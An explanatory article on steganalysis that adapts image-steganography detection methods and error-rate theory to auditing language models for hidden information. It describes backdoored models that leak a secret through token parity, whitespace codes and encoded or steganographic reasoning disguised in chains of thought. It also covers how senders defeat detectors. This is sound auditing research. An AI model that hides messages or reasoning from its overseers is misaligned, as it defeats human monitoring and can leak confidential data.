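# Steganalysis for auditing AI models: detecting hidden information in activations and outputs

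## What steganalysis looks for, and where a language model could hide information

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside ordinary-looking data, such as a photograph or a letter, so that onlookers don't suspect it exists. Cryptography makes a message unreadable but doesn't hide its existence. Steganalysis is the detection of hidden messages. Researchers developed most of its methods on digital images, and some now apply them to language models, the programs behind chatbots, which have several places where information could be hidden.

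The usual illustration of steganography is the prisoners' problem, which Gustavus Simmons published in 1984. Two accomplices in separate cells want to plan an escape. They may write to each other, but the warden's trustees carry the letters, and the warden lets through only what he can read in full and finds harmless. The prisoners accept these terms and try to hide the plan in innocent-looking letters. Simmons's warden also hoped to pass off forged letters as genuine, so the prisoners needed a way to check who had written each one. Later work mostly leaves out the forgeries. *A Comprehensive Survey of Digital Image Steganography and Steganalysis* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2024) concentrates on a passive warden, who reads everything and alters nothing. An active warden would also tamper with the letters, for instance by rewording them.

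A letter with no hidden message is a cover. Once a prisoner embeds a message in it, the letter becomes a stego object. The hidden message is the payload, though "payload" can also mean the message's length in bits. The auditor, called the "warden" or "steganalyst" in older texts, is whoever must decide whether an object has a payload.

Detection depends heavily on how much the auditor knows. *Imperfect Stegosystems* (Filler, 2011), a dissertation on hiding messages in images, adopts Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which assumes that the auditor knows the embedding method and the source of the covers, but not the secret key that sender and recipient share. The auditor of a language model may know less than this, since training could produce a code that no person designed.

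### Hiding three bits in three pixels

Least-significant-bit embedding is perhaps the simplest method for images. A greyscale image stores each pixel as a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Written in binary, an even number ends in 0 and an odd number in 1, and this last digit is the least significant bit. The sender overwrites it with one bit of the message. In Filler's notation the rule is

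y = x + m − (x mod 2),

where x is the cover pixel, m the message bit, y the stego pixel, and x mod 2 the remainder when x is divided by 2. Here is the rule at work on three pixels and the message 1, 1, 0:

| Cover pixel x | x mod 2 | Message bit m | Stego pixel y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 154 | 0 | 1 | 155 |
| 87 | 1 | 1 | 87 |
| 201 | 1 | 0 | 200 |

The recipient sees that the stego pixels are odd, odd and even, and reads 1, 1, 0. The middle pixel already had the right last digit. This happens about half the time, so a sender who fills a whole image alters about half of its pixels. The eye does not notice a change of one grey level. At one bit per pixel, an image of 512 by 512 pixels can hold 262,144 bits, or 32 kilobytes.

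The rule still leaves a trace. An even value either stays the same or rises by one, and an odd value either stays the same or falls by one, so 154 may become 155 but never 153. Many accurate detectors exploit this asymmetry. The sender can remove it by adding or subtracting one at random whenever the last bit doesn't match the message, a variant called least-significant-bit matching.

Both methods rely on the last digit of a pixel's value being close to noise in most photographs. Any cover needs some content that could plausibly have been different. Filler's example of an unusable cover is the decimal expansion of π, because anyone can compute the correct digits and spot a change. Text has plenty of such content, because a sentence can almost always continue in many ways.

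Filler describes two ways to embed a message besides altering an existing object. The sender can search existing images for one that happens to carry the right bits under an agreed rule, or create a new object that carries the message from the start. A language model that hides a message in its text uses the second method. The auditor therefore has no original text to compare with the suspect one, and the covers are the texts the same model would have written without a hidden message. Luo and colleagues explain that researchers who study AI-generated images likewise compare generated images that carry a message with generated images that do not, because camera photographs differ from generated images for reasons unrelated to a payload.

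### What there is to examine in a language model

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number in the model's vocabulary. For every token, the model computes a vector, a list of numbers that is often thousands long, and passes it through a stack of layers. The vector at a given layer and token is an activation. In most current models, each layer adds its result to a running total, called the residual stream, which the next layer takes as input. A chatbot user sees only the tokens, but someone who has the model's files can also record the activations.

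To find out what the numbers in an activation represent, researchers train a probe, a small classifier or regressor that predicts some property from activations. The test collections used in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) include a common one of 399,423 biographies from the web, each labeled with gender and occupation. If a probe trained on activations from some of these biographies can predict gender from the activations of others, the activations contain information about gender. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation vector by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A nonlinear probe, such as a small neural network, can also use squares, products and other combinations of the numbers.

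Concept erasure tries to edit a model's activations so that probes can no longer predict a chosen property from them, while changing as little else as possible. It can be used for fairness, for example to prevent a program that sorts job applicants from using their gender. It is also used in research, because removing a concept and watching the model's behaviour shows how far the model relied on it. *LEACE* (2023), which introduced an erasure method of the same name, proved that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess if and only if the average activation is the same for every value of the property. The method shifts the activations to make those averages equal, but its guarantee does not extend to nonlinear probes.

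The last thing to examine is the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. The model needs this text as a scratchpad for tasks with enough steps, so an auditor can draw some conclusions from what is missing. As Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) argue in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, if the reasoning that an ability requires is absent from the chain of thought, the model is not exercising that ability. This inference fails if the model can carry out the reasoning inside text that appears to be about something else.

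### Four things an auditor might look for

An auditor might look for a residual concept, a planted secret, steganographic messaging or encoded reasoning. A residual concept, the least sinister of these, is information about an erased property that can still be recovered from the edited activations. Suppose that one number in the activation is always 1 or −1 for biographies of women and 3 or −3 for biographies of men, with both signs equally common in each group. Both groups average zero, so a linear probe finds nothing. Squaring the number separates the groups, because the result is always 1 for women and 9 for men. Real activations are less tidy, but Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) warn in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* that nonlinear probes readily recover an attribute after linear erasure.

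Even a linear probe can succeed if the auditor applies it within a subgroup of the data. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) applied LEACE to vectors that image models had computed from chest X-rays, to erase whether the patient had a chest tube. Although nobody had deliberately hidden this information, it remained detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. LEACE had equalised the average vectors for patients with and without a tube across the whole dataset, which does not equalise them within each diagnosis.

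Here, a cover would be an activation that carries no information about the property. The auditor has no such activations, because producing them was the purpose of the erasure, and so compares the probe with a guess made without the activations. That guess can be better than chance. For example, chest tubes are associated with certain diagnoses, so knowing a patient's diagnosis helps predict whether they have one. Only what the probe adds to that guess is a leak from the activations.

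The word "residual" has three meanings in this field that are easy to confuse. A residual concept is what erasure failed to remove. The residual stream is the running total that carries activations from layer to layer, whatever they contain. In image steganalysis, a noise residual is a pixel's value minus the value predicted from neighbouring pixels. If the predicted value is 154 and the actual value is 155, the noise residual is 1.

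Unlike a residual concept, a planted secret is hidden deliberately. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (Westphal, Navaie and Rosas, 2026) studies an attacker who fine-tunes a model (trains it further on chosen examples) before an institution uses it on confidential data. When the prompt contains a four-letter secret, the model turns the letters into 32 bits and writes a fluent answer in which each of 32 tokens encodes one bit. In TrojanStego, the earlier attack this work builds on, an even token number stands for 0 and an odd one for 1. This is the parity code from the pixel example, except that the model chooses suitable tokens instead of altering pixels. An outsider who knows the code can then read the secret from text the institution publishes.

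Such an attack leaves a message in the text and also changes the model. An auditor searching for the planted secret looks for that change in the activations or the weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The natural cover to compare against is the model without the attack. Westphal and colleagues use the original model, from before the fine-tuning. A copy fine-tuned on harmless data would be a stricter comparison, because any fine-tuning shifts a model's behaviour somewhat.

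An auditor who has only the text looks for steganographic messaging, in which the model hides a given message in innocuous text but does no computing in the hidden format. Schulz and colleagues test several such codes, including one in which a single space between words means 0 and a double space means 1. To send 1, 0, 1 in a sentence that begins "The train covers 120 km", the model puts two spaces after "The", one after "train" and two after "covers". The cover for this code is the same sentence with ordinary spacing. For a code that affects the choice of words, the cover is the range of answers the model gives when it has no message to send.

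Encoded reasoning is step-by-step reasoning in a form that readers cannot follow, whether or not it looks innocuous. If a switch starts at 0 and each of three instructions flips it, its successive states are again 1, 0, 1, but this time the model has to work out the hidden values itself. Schulz and colleagues also use a code in which "disclaim" stands for 0 and "overshadow" for 1. Words like these appeared repeatedly in the chains of thought of OpenAI's o3. The model writes "overshadow disclaim overshadow", and to get the third word it has to take the state from the second and flip it. A reader cannot follow this but can see that something is odd, so strictly speaking, encoded reasoning of this kind has no cover. The useful comparisons are with the model's plain reasoning on the same task and with its answers when it writes no reasoning.

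Steganographic reasoning is encoded reasoning hidden in text that appears to be about something else. For example, a model might try several packings to find the most valuable set of items that fits in a knapsack. It packs item A in its first attempt, leaves it out of the second and packs it again in the third, and these choices record the states 1, 0, 1 for a second, hidden task. A reader sees a slightly laborious search for a good packing. The cover is the same kind of search by a model that has no second task and picks its trial packings arbitrarily. Unlike in the prison story, the sender and recipient are the same model at earlier and later points in a single text, so they don't need to agree on a key in advance, and the auditor has no second party to watch.

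Schulz and colleagues also distinguish all this from an unfaithful chain of thought, in which the written reasoning does not match the process that produced the answer. Such a text misleads its reader but need not contain a code. The terminology is unsettled. A 2025 paper by Skaf and colleagues, for example, uses "steganographic" even for encoded reasoning that is not disguised as innocuous text. Experimenters have elicited steganographic reasoning in narrow settings, but Schulz and colleagues, writing in 2026, knew of no case in a production model.

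### Detecting a message, estimating its length, reading it

Detecting whether a payload exists is the easiest of the auditor's three tasks, though any answer risks a false alarm or a missed message. In Filler's standard set-up, the sender encrypts the message before embedding it, which makes its bits look random. An auditor who reads the last binary digit of every pixel in a stego image therefore gets a meaningless string of zeros and ones, and a clean photograph gives a similar string. Detection has to rely on statistical differences between covers and stego objects, and it can succeed without recovering any of the message.

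Estimating the length of a hidden message is harder than detecting one. A detector only has to separate clean images from altered ones, but an estimator must also separate an image with a payload in 5% of its pixels from one with a payload in 10%. To read the message, the auditor must know which pixels carry it, in what order, and how to decrypt the result. The first officially reported use of steganography over the internet was by a Russian spy ring that the FBI exposed in 2010. According to Filler, investigators used the keys to get at the messages.

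This order of difficulty assumes a competent sender. TrojanStego used a fixed odd-even rule with no encryption, and Westphal and colleagues trained simple classifiers that recovered its payloads perfectly. When they replaced the rule with one that depends on a secret random seed, the messages became much harder to read from the text, but probes still recovered the secret more readily from the fine-tuned model's activations than from the original model's. For a residual concept, detecting and reading are largely the same, because a probe detects the concept by predicting its value.

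A message the auditor can read is also better evidence than a statistical anomaly. It shows directly that information passed from one place to another, while an anomaly in a fine-tuned model's output may be just a by-product of the fine-tuning.

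## Setting up a detection test and its error rates

An auditor examining an object for a hidden message must choose between two hypotheses, that the object is clean or that it is stego. Filler states them in terms of probability distributions. A clean image comes from the distribution of covers, which assigns a probability to every possible image, and a stego image comes from the distribution that embedding produces. If the auditor knows the length of the payload, there is only one stego distribution to consider, but otherwise there is one for each possible length.

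If both distributions were known, the best test would calculate how probable the object is under each and flag it when the ratio is high enough. Nobody knows the distribution of real photographs, so practical detectors calculate some other score and flag objects whose score exceeds a threshold.

A simplified case, adapted from one of Filler's proofs, shows how the threshold works. The covers are strings of 10,000 bits, and each bit is 1 with probability 0.4, independently of the others. The sender encrypts a message of 1,000 bits, so that about half of them are ones, and writes it over 1,000 randomly chosen positions. A clean string has 4,000 ones on average and a stego string has 4,100. Both counts vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 49. The auditor counts the ones and flags any string above the threshold:

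| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Missed-detection rate | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 ones | 50% | 2% | 26% |
| 4,050 ones | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 4,114 ones | 1% | 61% | 31% |

The false-alarm rate is the share of clean objects that the detector flags. The missed-detection rate is the share of stego objects that it labels clean. Raising the threshold lowers the false-alarm rate but raises the missed-detection rate. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of stego objects caught against the false-alarm rate for every threshold. Random guessing gives a diagonal line, and a good detector's curve rises far above it.

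The curves of two detectors can cross, in which case neither detector is better at every false-alarm rate. Researchers therefore often reduce the curve to one number. The image literature commonly uses the average error at the best threshold,

P_E = min ½ (P_FA + P_MD),

where P_FA is the false-alarm rate and P_MD the missed-detection rate. In the example, P_E is about 15%. A perfect detector has a P_E of 0, and a useless one has 50%.

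### When few objects carry a message

The average error gives both kinds of mistake equal weight, which suits a test set in which half the objects are stego. In practice, hidden messages may be rare. Suppose 1 object in 1,000 is stego, and a detector catches 80% of stego objects at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Among 100,000 objects, 100 are stego, and the detector flags 80 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 clean objects. Only about 7% of the flagged objects (80 of 1,079) contain a message.

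This detector has an average error of 10.5%. Another detector, which catches 79.1% of stego objects at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, has the same average error, but 44% of the objects it flags are stego. An auditor looking for something rare should therefore ask for the detection rate at a very low false-alarm rate. Measuring a false-alarm rate that low takes many clean objects, because at 0.1%, a test on 1,000 clean objects produces one false alarm on average, which is too few for a reliable estimate.

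Combining evidence from several objects also helps. Suppose that 1 sender in 1,000 hides messages, and does so in every object. The auditor runs the first detector on two objects from each sender and accuses a sender only if the detector flags both. If the detector's errors on the two objects are independent, the auditor catches 64% of the guilty senders and accuses 0.01% of the innocent ones, so about 86% of the accusations are correct. But the errors may well not be independent, because if an innocent sender's camera produces images that resemble stego images, the detector may flag all of them.

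### A limit on every detector

A detector that performs badly may simply be a bad detector. To find out how safe a message is from any detector, including those that nobody has built yet, researchers use a measure that the cryptographer Christian Cachin proposed. It is the relative entropy, also called the Kullback-Leibler divergence, between the distribution of covers P and the distribution of stego objects Q:

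D = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x) / Q(x)).

The sum runs over all possible objects x. The ratio P(x)/Q(x) is how many times more probable an object is as a cover than as a stego object, and D is the average of the logarithm of this ratio over covers. With logarithms to base 2, D is in bits. If the two distributions are identical, D is zero, no detector can do better than guessing, and the steganographic scheme is called perfectly secure.

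The limit on detectors follows from the fact that processing data cannot increase relative entropy. A detector turns each object into a verdict, "clean" or "stego", so the relative entropy between its verdicts on covers and its verdicts on stego objects is at most D. Suppose the detector never raises a false alarm. Covers then get the verdict "clean" with probability 1, and stego objects get it with probability P_MD. The relative entropy between the verdicts is log₂(1/P_MD), and since this is at most D,

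P_MD ≥ 2^(−D).

For D = 0.01 bits, the right-hand side is 0.993, so any detector without false alarms misses at least 99.3% of the stego objects. Tolerating some false alarms doesn't help much. By the general form of the inequality, which Filler also gives, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate can catch at most about 2.7% of the stego objects.

A sender who uses the scheme repeatedly soon loses this protection, because the relative entropies of independent objects add up. If the sender hides a message in each of 1,000 independent objects and the auditor judges them all together, D is 10 bits and the bound falls to 2^(−10), or about 0.1%. An auditor may still catch fewer than 99.9% of such senders, because the bound only limits how well a detector can perform, and at 10 bits that limit is weak.

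This argument holds for a language model's answers or activations as much as for photographs, because it doesn't depend on what the objects are. The hard part is finding D. For real photographs, as Filler stresses, both the sender and the auditor have to estimate the distributions from a limited number of examples.

### The square-root law

Because evidence accumulates across covers, the amount of information a sender can hide securely grows only with the square root of the space available (Ker, 2010, *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*). Ker first proved a version of this square-root law in 2006, for payloads spread over many objects.

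The square root comes from chance variation in the number of ones. In the example of the strings of bits, overwriting m positions raises the expected count by 0.1 × m, but the chance variation that hides this increase grows only with the square root of the string's length, n. In a string of 10,000 bits, overwriting 1,000 positions shifts the count by about two standard deviations. In a string of 40,000 bits, the standard deviation is twice as large, so the sender can overwrite 2,000 positions at the same risk. In a string of a million bits, the sender can overwrite 10,000 positions at that risk, which is 1% of the string, compared with 10% of the 10,000-bit string.

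Relative entropy gives the same answer. If covers have ones with probability p and message bits are ones with probability q, Filler's calculation leads to

D ≈ (m²/n) × (p − q)² / (2p(1 − p) ln 2)

bits when the sender overwrites a small share of the positions. For all three strings above, D is about 3 bits. Keeping D constant requires m to grow in proportion to √n.

This also explains how a sender with 1,000 objects could stay as safe as one with a single object. The sender has to reduce D per object by a factor of 1,000. For small payloads, D is roughly proportional to the square of the payload, so the payload per object has to shrink by a factor of about 32. The 1,000 objects together then carry only about 32 times as much as the single object.

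Pixels in a photograph, unlike the bits in these strings, depend on their neighbours. Filler, Ker and Fridrich (2009), in *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers*, proved the law for a simple form of such dependence, under three assumptions:

- The cover is a stationary Markov chain, which means that each pixel depends directly only on the one before it, in the same way throughout the image.
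- The embedding changes each pixel independently of the changes to other pixels.
- The scheme is not perfectly secure.

If the number of changes grows faster than √n, the auditor can make both error rates as small as desired by examining large enough covers. If it grows more slowly, D tends to zero. The proof assumes the auditor knows the cover distribution completely, but Filler notes that the law applies whenever the auditor can build a detector that does better than guessing.

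Experiments on real images agree fairly well with the theory. In *The square root law of steganographic capacity*, Ker, Pevný and colleagues (2008) tested three real embedding methods. In one set of results that Filler reproduces, the covers were JPEG files, which store an image as a list of frequency coefficients. For each number n of non-zero coefficients, the researchers searched for the largest payload that kept the detector's average error at a fixed level. This payload grew as n to the power 0.532 for an error of 10% and 0.535 for an error of 25%. A square root would be a power of 0.5, and simple proportionality a power of 1.

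Newer embedding methods are adaptive, meaning they place changes where the cover is hardest to predict. In *Empirical Validation of the Square Root Law of Steganography*, Vlasov (2019) repeated the earlier experiments with adaptive embedding and improved detectors on two large sets of images, and the law still appeared to hold. √n × log n also described the safe payload well. There is a theoretical reason to expect the log n factor, because the law limits the number of changes, and a sender can convey additional bits through the choice of which pixels to change.

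For the expected scaling to hold, larger covers also have to be similar to the smaller ones. *Payload Scaling for Adaptive Steganography*, a later study of adaptive methods, observed this scaling in images cropped so that large and small ones had the same mix of places where changes are easy or hard to detect. A photograph that is larger only because it includes more blank sky offers little extra room for hidden data.

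Detectability also depends on the length of the secret key, which tells the recipient which positions carry the message. A short key allows only a few possible sets of positions. Ker showed that the key must grow at least in proportion to the payload for the square-root law to hold. With a shorter key, an auditor can detect payloads that would otherwise escape detection.

The law does not hold if the scheme is perfectly secure. D then stays at zero however many objects the sender uses, and the safe payload grows in proportion to the space. Perfect security requires the sender to know the cover distribution exactly, which is unrealistic for photographs but possible for text that a language model generates. Some schemes for such text do reach D = 0.

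The argument about many objects should also apply to a model that uses an imperfect scheme to hide messages in many independent answers. The 2009 proof does not cover a single long answer, because choosing a different token to encode a bit can change the probabilities of all later tokens, so the changes are not independent.

### Choosing a detector and its training data

Detectors differ in how much they assume about the embedding method. A targeted detector exploits a known weakness of one method, such as the asymmetry of least-significant-bit embedding. It can be very accurate, but the sender may defeat it by switching to another method, such as least-significant-bit matching. A universal detector, which Filler calls "blind", measures many statistical features that vary little with an image's content but change under embedding. A classifier learns to combine these features.

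In two-class training, the auditor trains the classifier on both covers and stego objects. Filler's experiments, for example, split a large database of images in half, embed random messages to produce stego versions, train on one half and measure the average error on the other. Even a "blind" detector trained this way depends on knowing the embedding method, because someone has to make the stego examples. It may do worse if the suspect uses another method or a different payload length, a problem called stego-source mismatch.

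In one-class training, the auditor trains the detector only on covers, and it flags whatever looks unlike them. The auditor doesn't have to guess the hiding method, which is useful if a language model may have developed its code during training. But the detector can also flag harmless data that is merely unusual. For example, a detector trained on a chatbot's English answers might flag an answer in Welsh.

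Both kinds of training need covers, and the choice of covers determines what a positive result means. If the covers for testing a fine-tuned model come from the original model, a positive result may mean only that fine-tuning took place. For reasoning text, it can be unclear what would count as a benign cover.

### When the covers come from the wrong source

A detector trained on covers from one source is often less accurate on covers from another, a problem called cover-source mismatch. For images, *Deep Learning in steganography and steganalysis from 2015 to 2018* (2019) lists differences in sensor, camera settings, image size and digital processing among the causes. A difference in just one of these can greatly reduce accuracy.

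Abecidan, Itier and colleagues (2022), in *Using Set Covering to Generate Databases for Holistic Steganalysis*, measured how a detector's error rate changes when the test images were processed differently from the training images. They processed 1,115 raw images from a single camera model in 243 ways, using different combinations of settings for operations such as denoising, sharpening and downsampling, and trained a separate detector on each resulting set. One detector, trained on images without denoising, had an error rate of 5% on new images processed in the same way and 77% on images that differed only in having the maximum denoising. A detector trained on the denoised images had an error rate of 0.18% on images of that kind and 48% on those without denoising.

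An error of 77% is worse than guessing. P_E cannot exceed 50%, because it uses the best threshold for the images being tested, but here the detector kept the decision rule it had learned in training. Reversing all its classifications would have reduced the error to 23%, but an auditor would need images from the new source already known to be clean or stego to discover this. Abecidan and colleagues used an unusually large payload, 1.5 bits per pixel, because at a more typical payload many of the detectors learned nothing even about their own source, which would have hidden any effect of mismatch.

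Researchers have tried several remedies. *Detection of Classifier Inconsistencies in Image Steganalysis* (2019) describes training one detector on a mixture of sources, or training several detectors, each on a different source, and using the one whose source is closest to the suspect images. The auditor can choose one detector for the whole set of images or choose separately for each image. Another approach adds the suspect images to the training data without labels.

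Abecidan and colleagues searched for a small set of processing methods to train detectors on. For each of the 243 methods, at least one detector trained on a method from the set had to do nearly as well as a detector trained on that method itself. Five methods were enough to keep the extra error within 10 percentage points, and 26 kept it within 2. Denoising, sharpening and downsampling mattered most.

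They then tested a neural network detector on Flickr photographs, whose processing was unknown. The network had an error rate of 24% when trained on other Flickr images. Training it on three large reference collections instead raised the error by 16 to 19 percentage points. Training it on images made with the best selection of processing methods raised the error by only 10 points, with about a sixth as many images. Random selections of the same size raised it by 17 points on average.

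This is a real improvement, but the error is still about 34%. The gain also varied from 10 to 18 points across the five selections tested on Flickr, and an auditor could not have known beforehand which would do best. On an older research collection, the selection that did best on Flickr added 13 points, while random selections added 7.

Given results like these, an auditor may sometimes do better to give no verdict. The 2019 survey of deep learning suggests that the ultimate solution may be to detect the mismatch, then raise an alarm or withhold the decision. For a language model, the prompts, sampling settings and fine-tuning data might correspond to the camera and processing. A false-alarm rate measured under one combination of prompts, settings and data may not hold under another, so the auditor should remeasure it on clean outputs produced under the same conditions as the suspect ones.

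## Detecting messages with means, variances and higher moments

The simplest statistical detectors count pixel values. An image's histogram lists how many pixels have each grey level and ignores where those pixels are. Least-significant-bit embedding only changes a pixel's value to the other value in its pair, such as from 154 to 155 or back. This changes the histogram predictably because the bits of an encrypted message look random, so about half of the overwritten pixels in each pair end up with the even value, whatever the proportion was before.

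In this made-up example, the third column gives the expected counts and the last includes some chance variation:

| Pair of values | Clean image | Half the pixels overwritten | All pixels overwritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 152 and 153 | 1,000 and 600 | 900 and 700 | 812 and 788 |
| 154 and 155 | 1,200 and 800 | 1,100 and 900 | 985 and 1,015 |
| 156 and 157 | 500 and 900 | 600 and 800 | 709 and 691 |

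The two counts in a pair always add up to the same total. An auditor who has only the suspect image can therefore still work out what full embedding would produce, namely two roughly equal counts. Andreas Westfeld and Andreas Pfitzmann based their chi-square attack on this observation. As Provos (2001), in *Defending Against Statistical Steganalysis*, describes it, the attack measures how far the even values are from having half of each pair's total:

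χ² = Σ (nᵢ − eᵢ)² / eᵢ,

where nᵢ is the count of the even value in pair i and eᵢ is half the total for that pair. In the example, χ² is 147 for the clean image, 37 for the half-filled one and 0.5 for the full one. The chi-square distribution converts this figure into a probability p, which is roughly how often chance alone would make the pairs at least this unequal in an image full of hidden bits. For the full image p is 77%, and for the half-filled one it is about 1 in 100 million.

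A high p is therefore grounds for suspicion, the reverse of an ordinary significance test. However, p is not the probability that the image contains a message. The test classifies the half-filled image as clean because its pairs are still far from equal. *Securing LSB embedding against structural steganalysis* (2020) likewise notes that the attack works well only at high embedding rates.

Detection also depends on the position of the message. The original attack starts with a small sample at the beginning of the image and gradually enlarges it. If the sender fills the pixels in order, the first samples consist entirely of overwritten pixels, and p stays high until the sample extends well past the end of the message. A sender can avoid this pattern by scattering the same message across the image. Provos responded with an extended test, which slides a fixed-size sample across the image and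 can detect partial distortions. To choose the sample size, Provos ran the test on wrongly matched pairs, such as 3 with 4 instead of 2 with 3, and looked for a size that raised no alarm.

### Restoring the histogram

Provos also wrote OutGuess, a program that defeats both versions of the test. It works on JPEG files, which store each block of 8 by 8 pixels as 64 whole numbers called frequency coefficients. An earlier program, Jsteg, hid messages in the last binary digits of these coefficients, which left the same trace as hiding them in pixels. For example, it brought the counts of 2s and 3s closer together.

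OutGuess scatters the message over at most half of the usable coefficients, then changes some of the others to compensate. If embedding has turned a 2 into a 3, the program turns a 3 that carries no message into a 2. Once it has matched every change, the histogram is identical to the original, so no test based only on counts of these coefficients can distinguish the two images.

The program can run out of coefficients to correct with. Let f be the count of the commoner value in a pair, f′ the count of the rarer one, and α the share of coefficients that carry the message. Embedding turns about αf/2 of the commoner values into the rarer one and αf′/2 the other way, a net shift of α(f − f′)/2. To reverse it, OutGuess has only the (1 − α)f′ coefficients with the rarer value that carry no message. Full correction is therefore possible only if

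α ≤ 2f′ / (f + f′).

With counts of 3,000 and 1,000, the limit is 50%. At that limit, embedding shifts 500 coefficients, and exactly 500 are available to shift back. OutGuess can calculate the largest safe message before it embeds anything, but that message is safe only from tests based on counts.

Provos tried the program on 54 photographs, hiding the first chapter of Lewis Carroll's *The Hunting of the Snark*, about 14,700 bits after compression. In the clean images, 63.4% of the usable last digits were ones. Embedding lowered this to 59.1%, and the corrections brought it back to 62.9%. The extended test detected the message only when the corrections were left out. An earlier version of the correction had balanced zeros against ones without checking which coefficients they came from. It pushed the counts within pairs closer together and made the message easier to detect than it was with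 no correction.

The successful correction altered about 2,970 coefficients per image on top of the roughly 7,350 changes that a random message of this length needs. A detector that measures something other than the histogram therefore has about 40% more changes to find.

Another way to preserve a statistic is to leave certain groups of pixels untouched. Böhme and Westfeld's *Exploiting Preserved Statistics for Steganalysis* presents a detector that takes advantage of this precaution. It detected messages hidden this way more reliably than the chi-square attack detects the same messages when the sender overwrites last digits across the whole image. Leaving pixels untouched also reduced the maximum payload.

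### Why higher moments help

A moment is the average of a power of a variable. The first moment is the mean. Variance is the average squared deviation from the mean. Skewness averages the cubes of these deviations and measures how lopsided a distribution is. Kurtosis averages their fourth powers, so it responds strongly to rare, extreme values. Statisticians divide these two averages by the third and fourth powers of the standard deviation, respectively, to make them independent of the variable's units.

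Kurtosis can distinguish two variables that have the same mean and variance. For example, one variable might equal 1 or −1 with equal probability, while another equals 0 three-quarters of the time and otherwise 2 or −2 with equal probability. Both distributions are symmetric with a mean of 0. Their variances are also equal, because the average square is 1 for the first variable and ¼ × 4 = 1 for the second. But the average fourth power is 1 for the first and ¼ × 16 = 4 for the second. Since both standard deviations are 1, these averages are also the kurtoses.

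Higher moments of the JPEG coefficients would not expose OutGuess, because they depend only on the histogram, which the program preserves. The auditor has to measure something the sender did not protect. One candidate is the contrast between nearby pixels, which is close to zero in smooth parts of a photograph and large at edges, rather like the second variable above.

Embedding a message affects such a quantity much like adding noise. If the second variable also moves up or down by 0.5 at random, its variance rises from 1 to 1.25 and its kurtosis falls from 4 to about 3.6, because values that were exactly zero now spread out. An auditor without the original image can't tell whether a higher variance comes from a message or from a busier scene. Kurtosis doesn't depend on overall contrast, but it also differs between scenes, so one such statistic is rarely enough to detect a message.

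### Lyu and Farid's 72 features

In *Detecting Hidden Messages Using Higher-Order Statistics and Support Vector Machines* (2002), Lyu and Farid combined 72 of these numbers in a universal detector. It processes a greyscale image in four steps.

1. Filters split the image into a blurred version and three sets of fine detail, which respond to vertical, horizontal and diagonal structure. The program shrinks the blurred version to half its width and height and splits it again, and so on for four scales. This is a wavelet-like decomposition, and each set of detail coefficients is a subband.
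2. For the three subbands at each of the three finest scales, the program calculates the mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis of the coefficients. Nine subbands with four statistics each give 36 features.
3. The program then predicts the size of each coefficient, ignoring its sign, from seven related ones. For a vertical coefficient these are its four neighbours in the same subband, the vertical coefficient at the same place one scale coarser, and the diagonal coefficients at both scales. The prediction is a weighted sum, with weights that minimise the total squared error for that subband of that image. The same four statistics of the prediction errors give another 36 features.
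4. A classifier, trained on clean and stego images, decides which of the two the 72 features resemble more.

The error in the third step is the base-2 logarithm of the actual size divided by the predicted size. For an actual size of 12, the error is 0 if the prediction is 12 and −1 if the prediction is 24. The method uses the coarsest scale only to predict the scale below it and takes no features from it.

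The classifier was a support vector machine, which treats each image as a point in 72 dimensions and separates the two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. A linear machine uses a flat boundary and allows some points to fall on the wrong side. A nonlinear one can use a curved boundary, which helps if the values that are suspicious for one feature depend on the values of others.

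### How well the features worked

Lyu and Farid trained on 1,800 clean photographs and an equal number of stego images. The hidden messages were themselves small pictures, cut from other photographs. With the false-alarm rate set to 1%, the detector caught these shares of OutGuess images:

| Size of hidden picture | Linear, histogram restored | Nonlinear, histogram restored | Nonlinear, histogram not restored |
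|---|---|---|---|
| 256 × 256 pixels | 78.4% | 95.6% | 98.9% |
| 128 × 128 pixels | 40.7% | 82.2% | 93.8% |
| 64 × 64 pixels | 14.8% | 54.7% | 72.6% |
| 32 × 32 pixels | 3.7% | 21.4% | 33.2% |

Restoring the histogram still made the message harder to detect, but no longer made it undetectable. The detector also worked on images made with Jsteg, a program not used in its training. The linear version caught over 92% of these images at every message size except the smallest, where it caught 52%.

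The figures for the largest message come from fewer than 300 stego images, because many photographs were too small to hold it. A more serious weakness is that all 1,800 clean images were in the training set, so the 1% false-alarm rate was measured on photographs the classifier had already seen. The rate could be higher on new ones.

The features also missed some methods. The detector did barely better than chance against F5, another program that hides messages in JPEGs. Calculating the features separately for red, green and blue, and using each colour to help predict the others, raised the detection rate to 42% for the smallest message and 90% for the largest.

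Lyu and Farid (2006), in *Steganalysis Using Higher-Order Image Statistics*, ran a larger experiment with 40,000 colour photographs and held out 8,000 for testing. This version used 432 features, half of them from a second decomposition that describes local phase, roughly how edges and other patterns line up. The table gives the average detection rate over five programs that hide messages in JPEGs, including OutGuess and F5. Payload is a percentage of the largest message each program could embed in an average image.

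| Payload | Linear, 1% false alarms | Nonlinear, 1% false alarms | Nonlinear, 0.1% false alarms | One-class, 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 44.7% | 78.2% | 70.7% | 76.9% |
| 78% | 26.7% | 64.5% | 56.5% | 61.5% |
| 20% | 11.2% | 37.0% | 27.7% | 30.3% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 7.8% | 3.9% | 5.4% |

At 5% of capacity, the nonlinear detector misses more than 90% of messages, and the linear one flags stego images no more often than clean ones. The one-class detector does surprisingly well given that it learns only from clean images. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.1% reduces detection by less than ten percentage points at any payload, a worthwhile tradeoff if hidden messages are rare.

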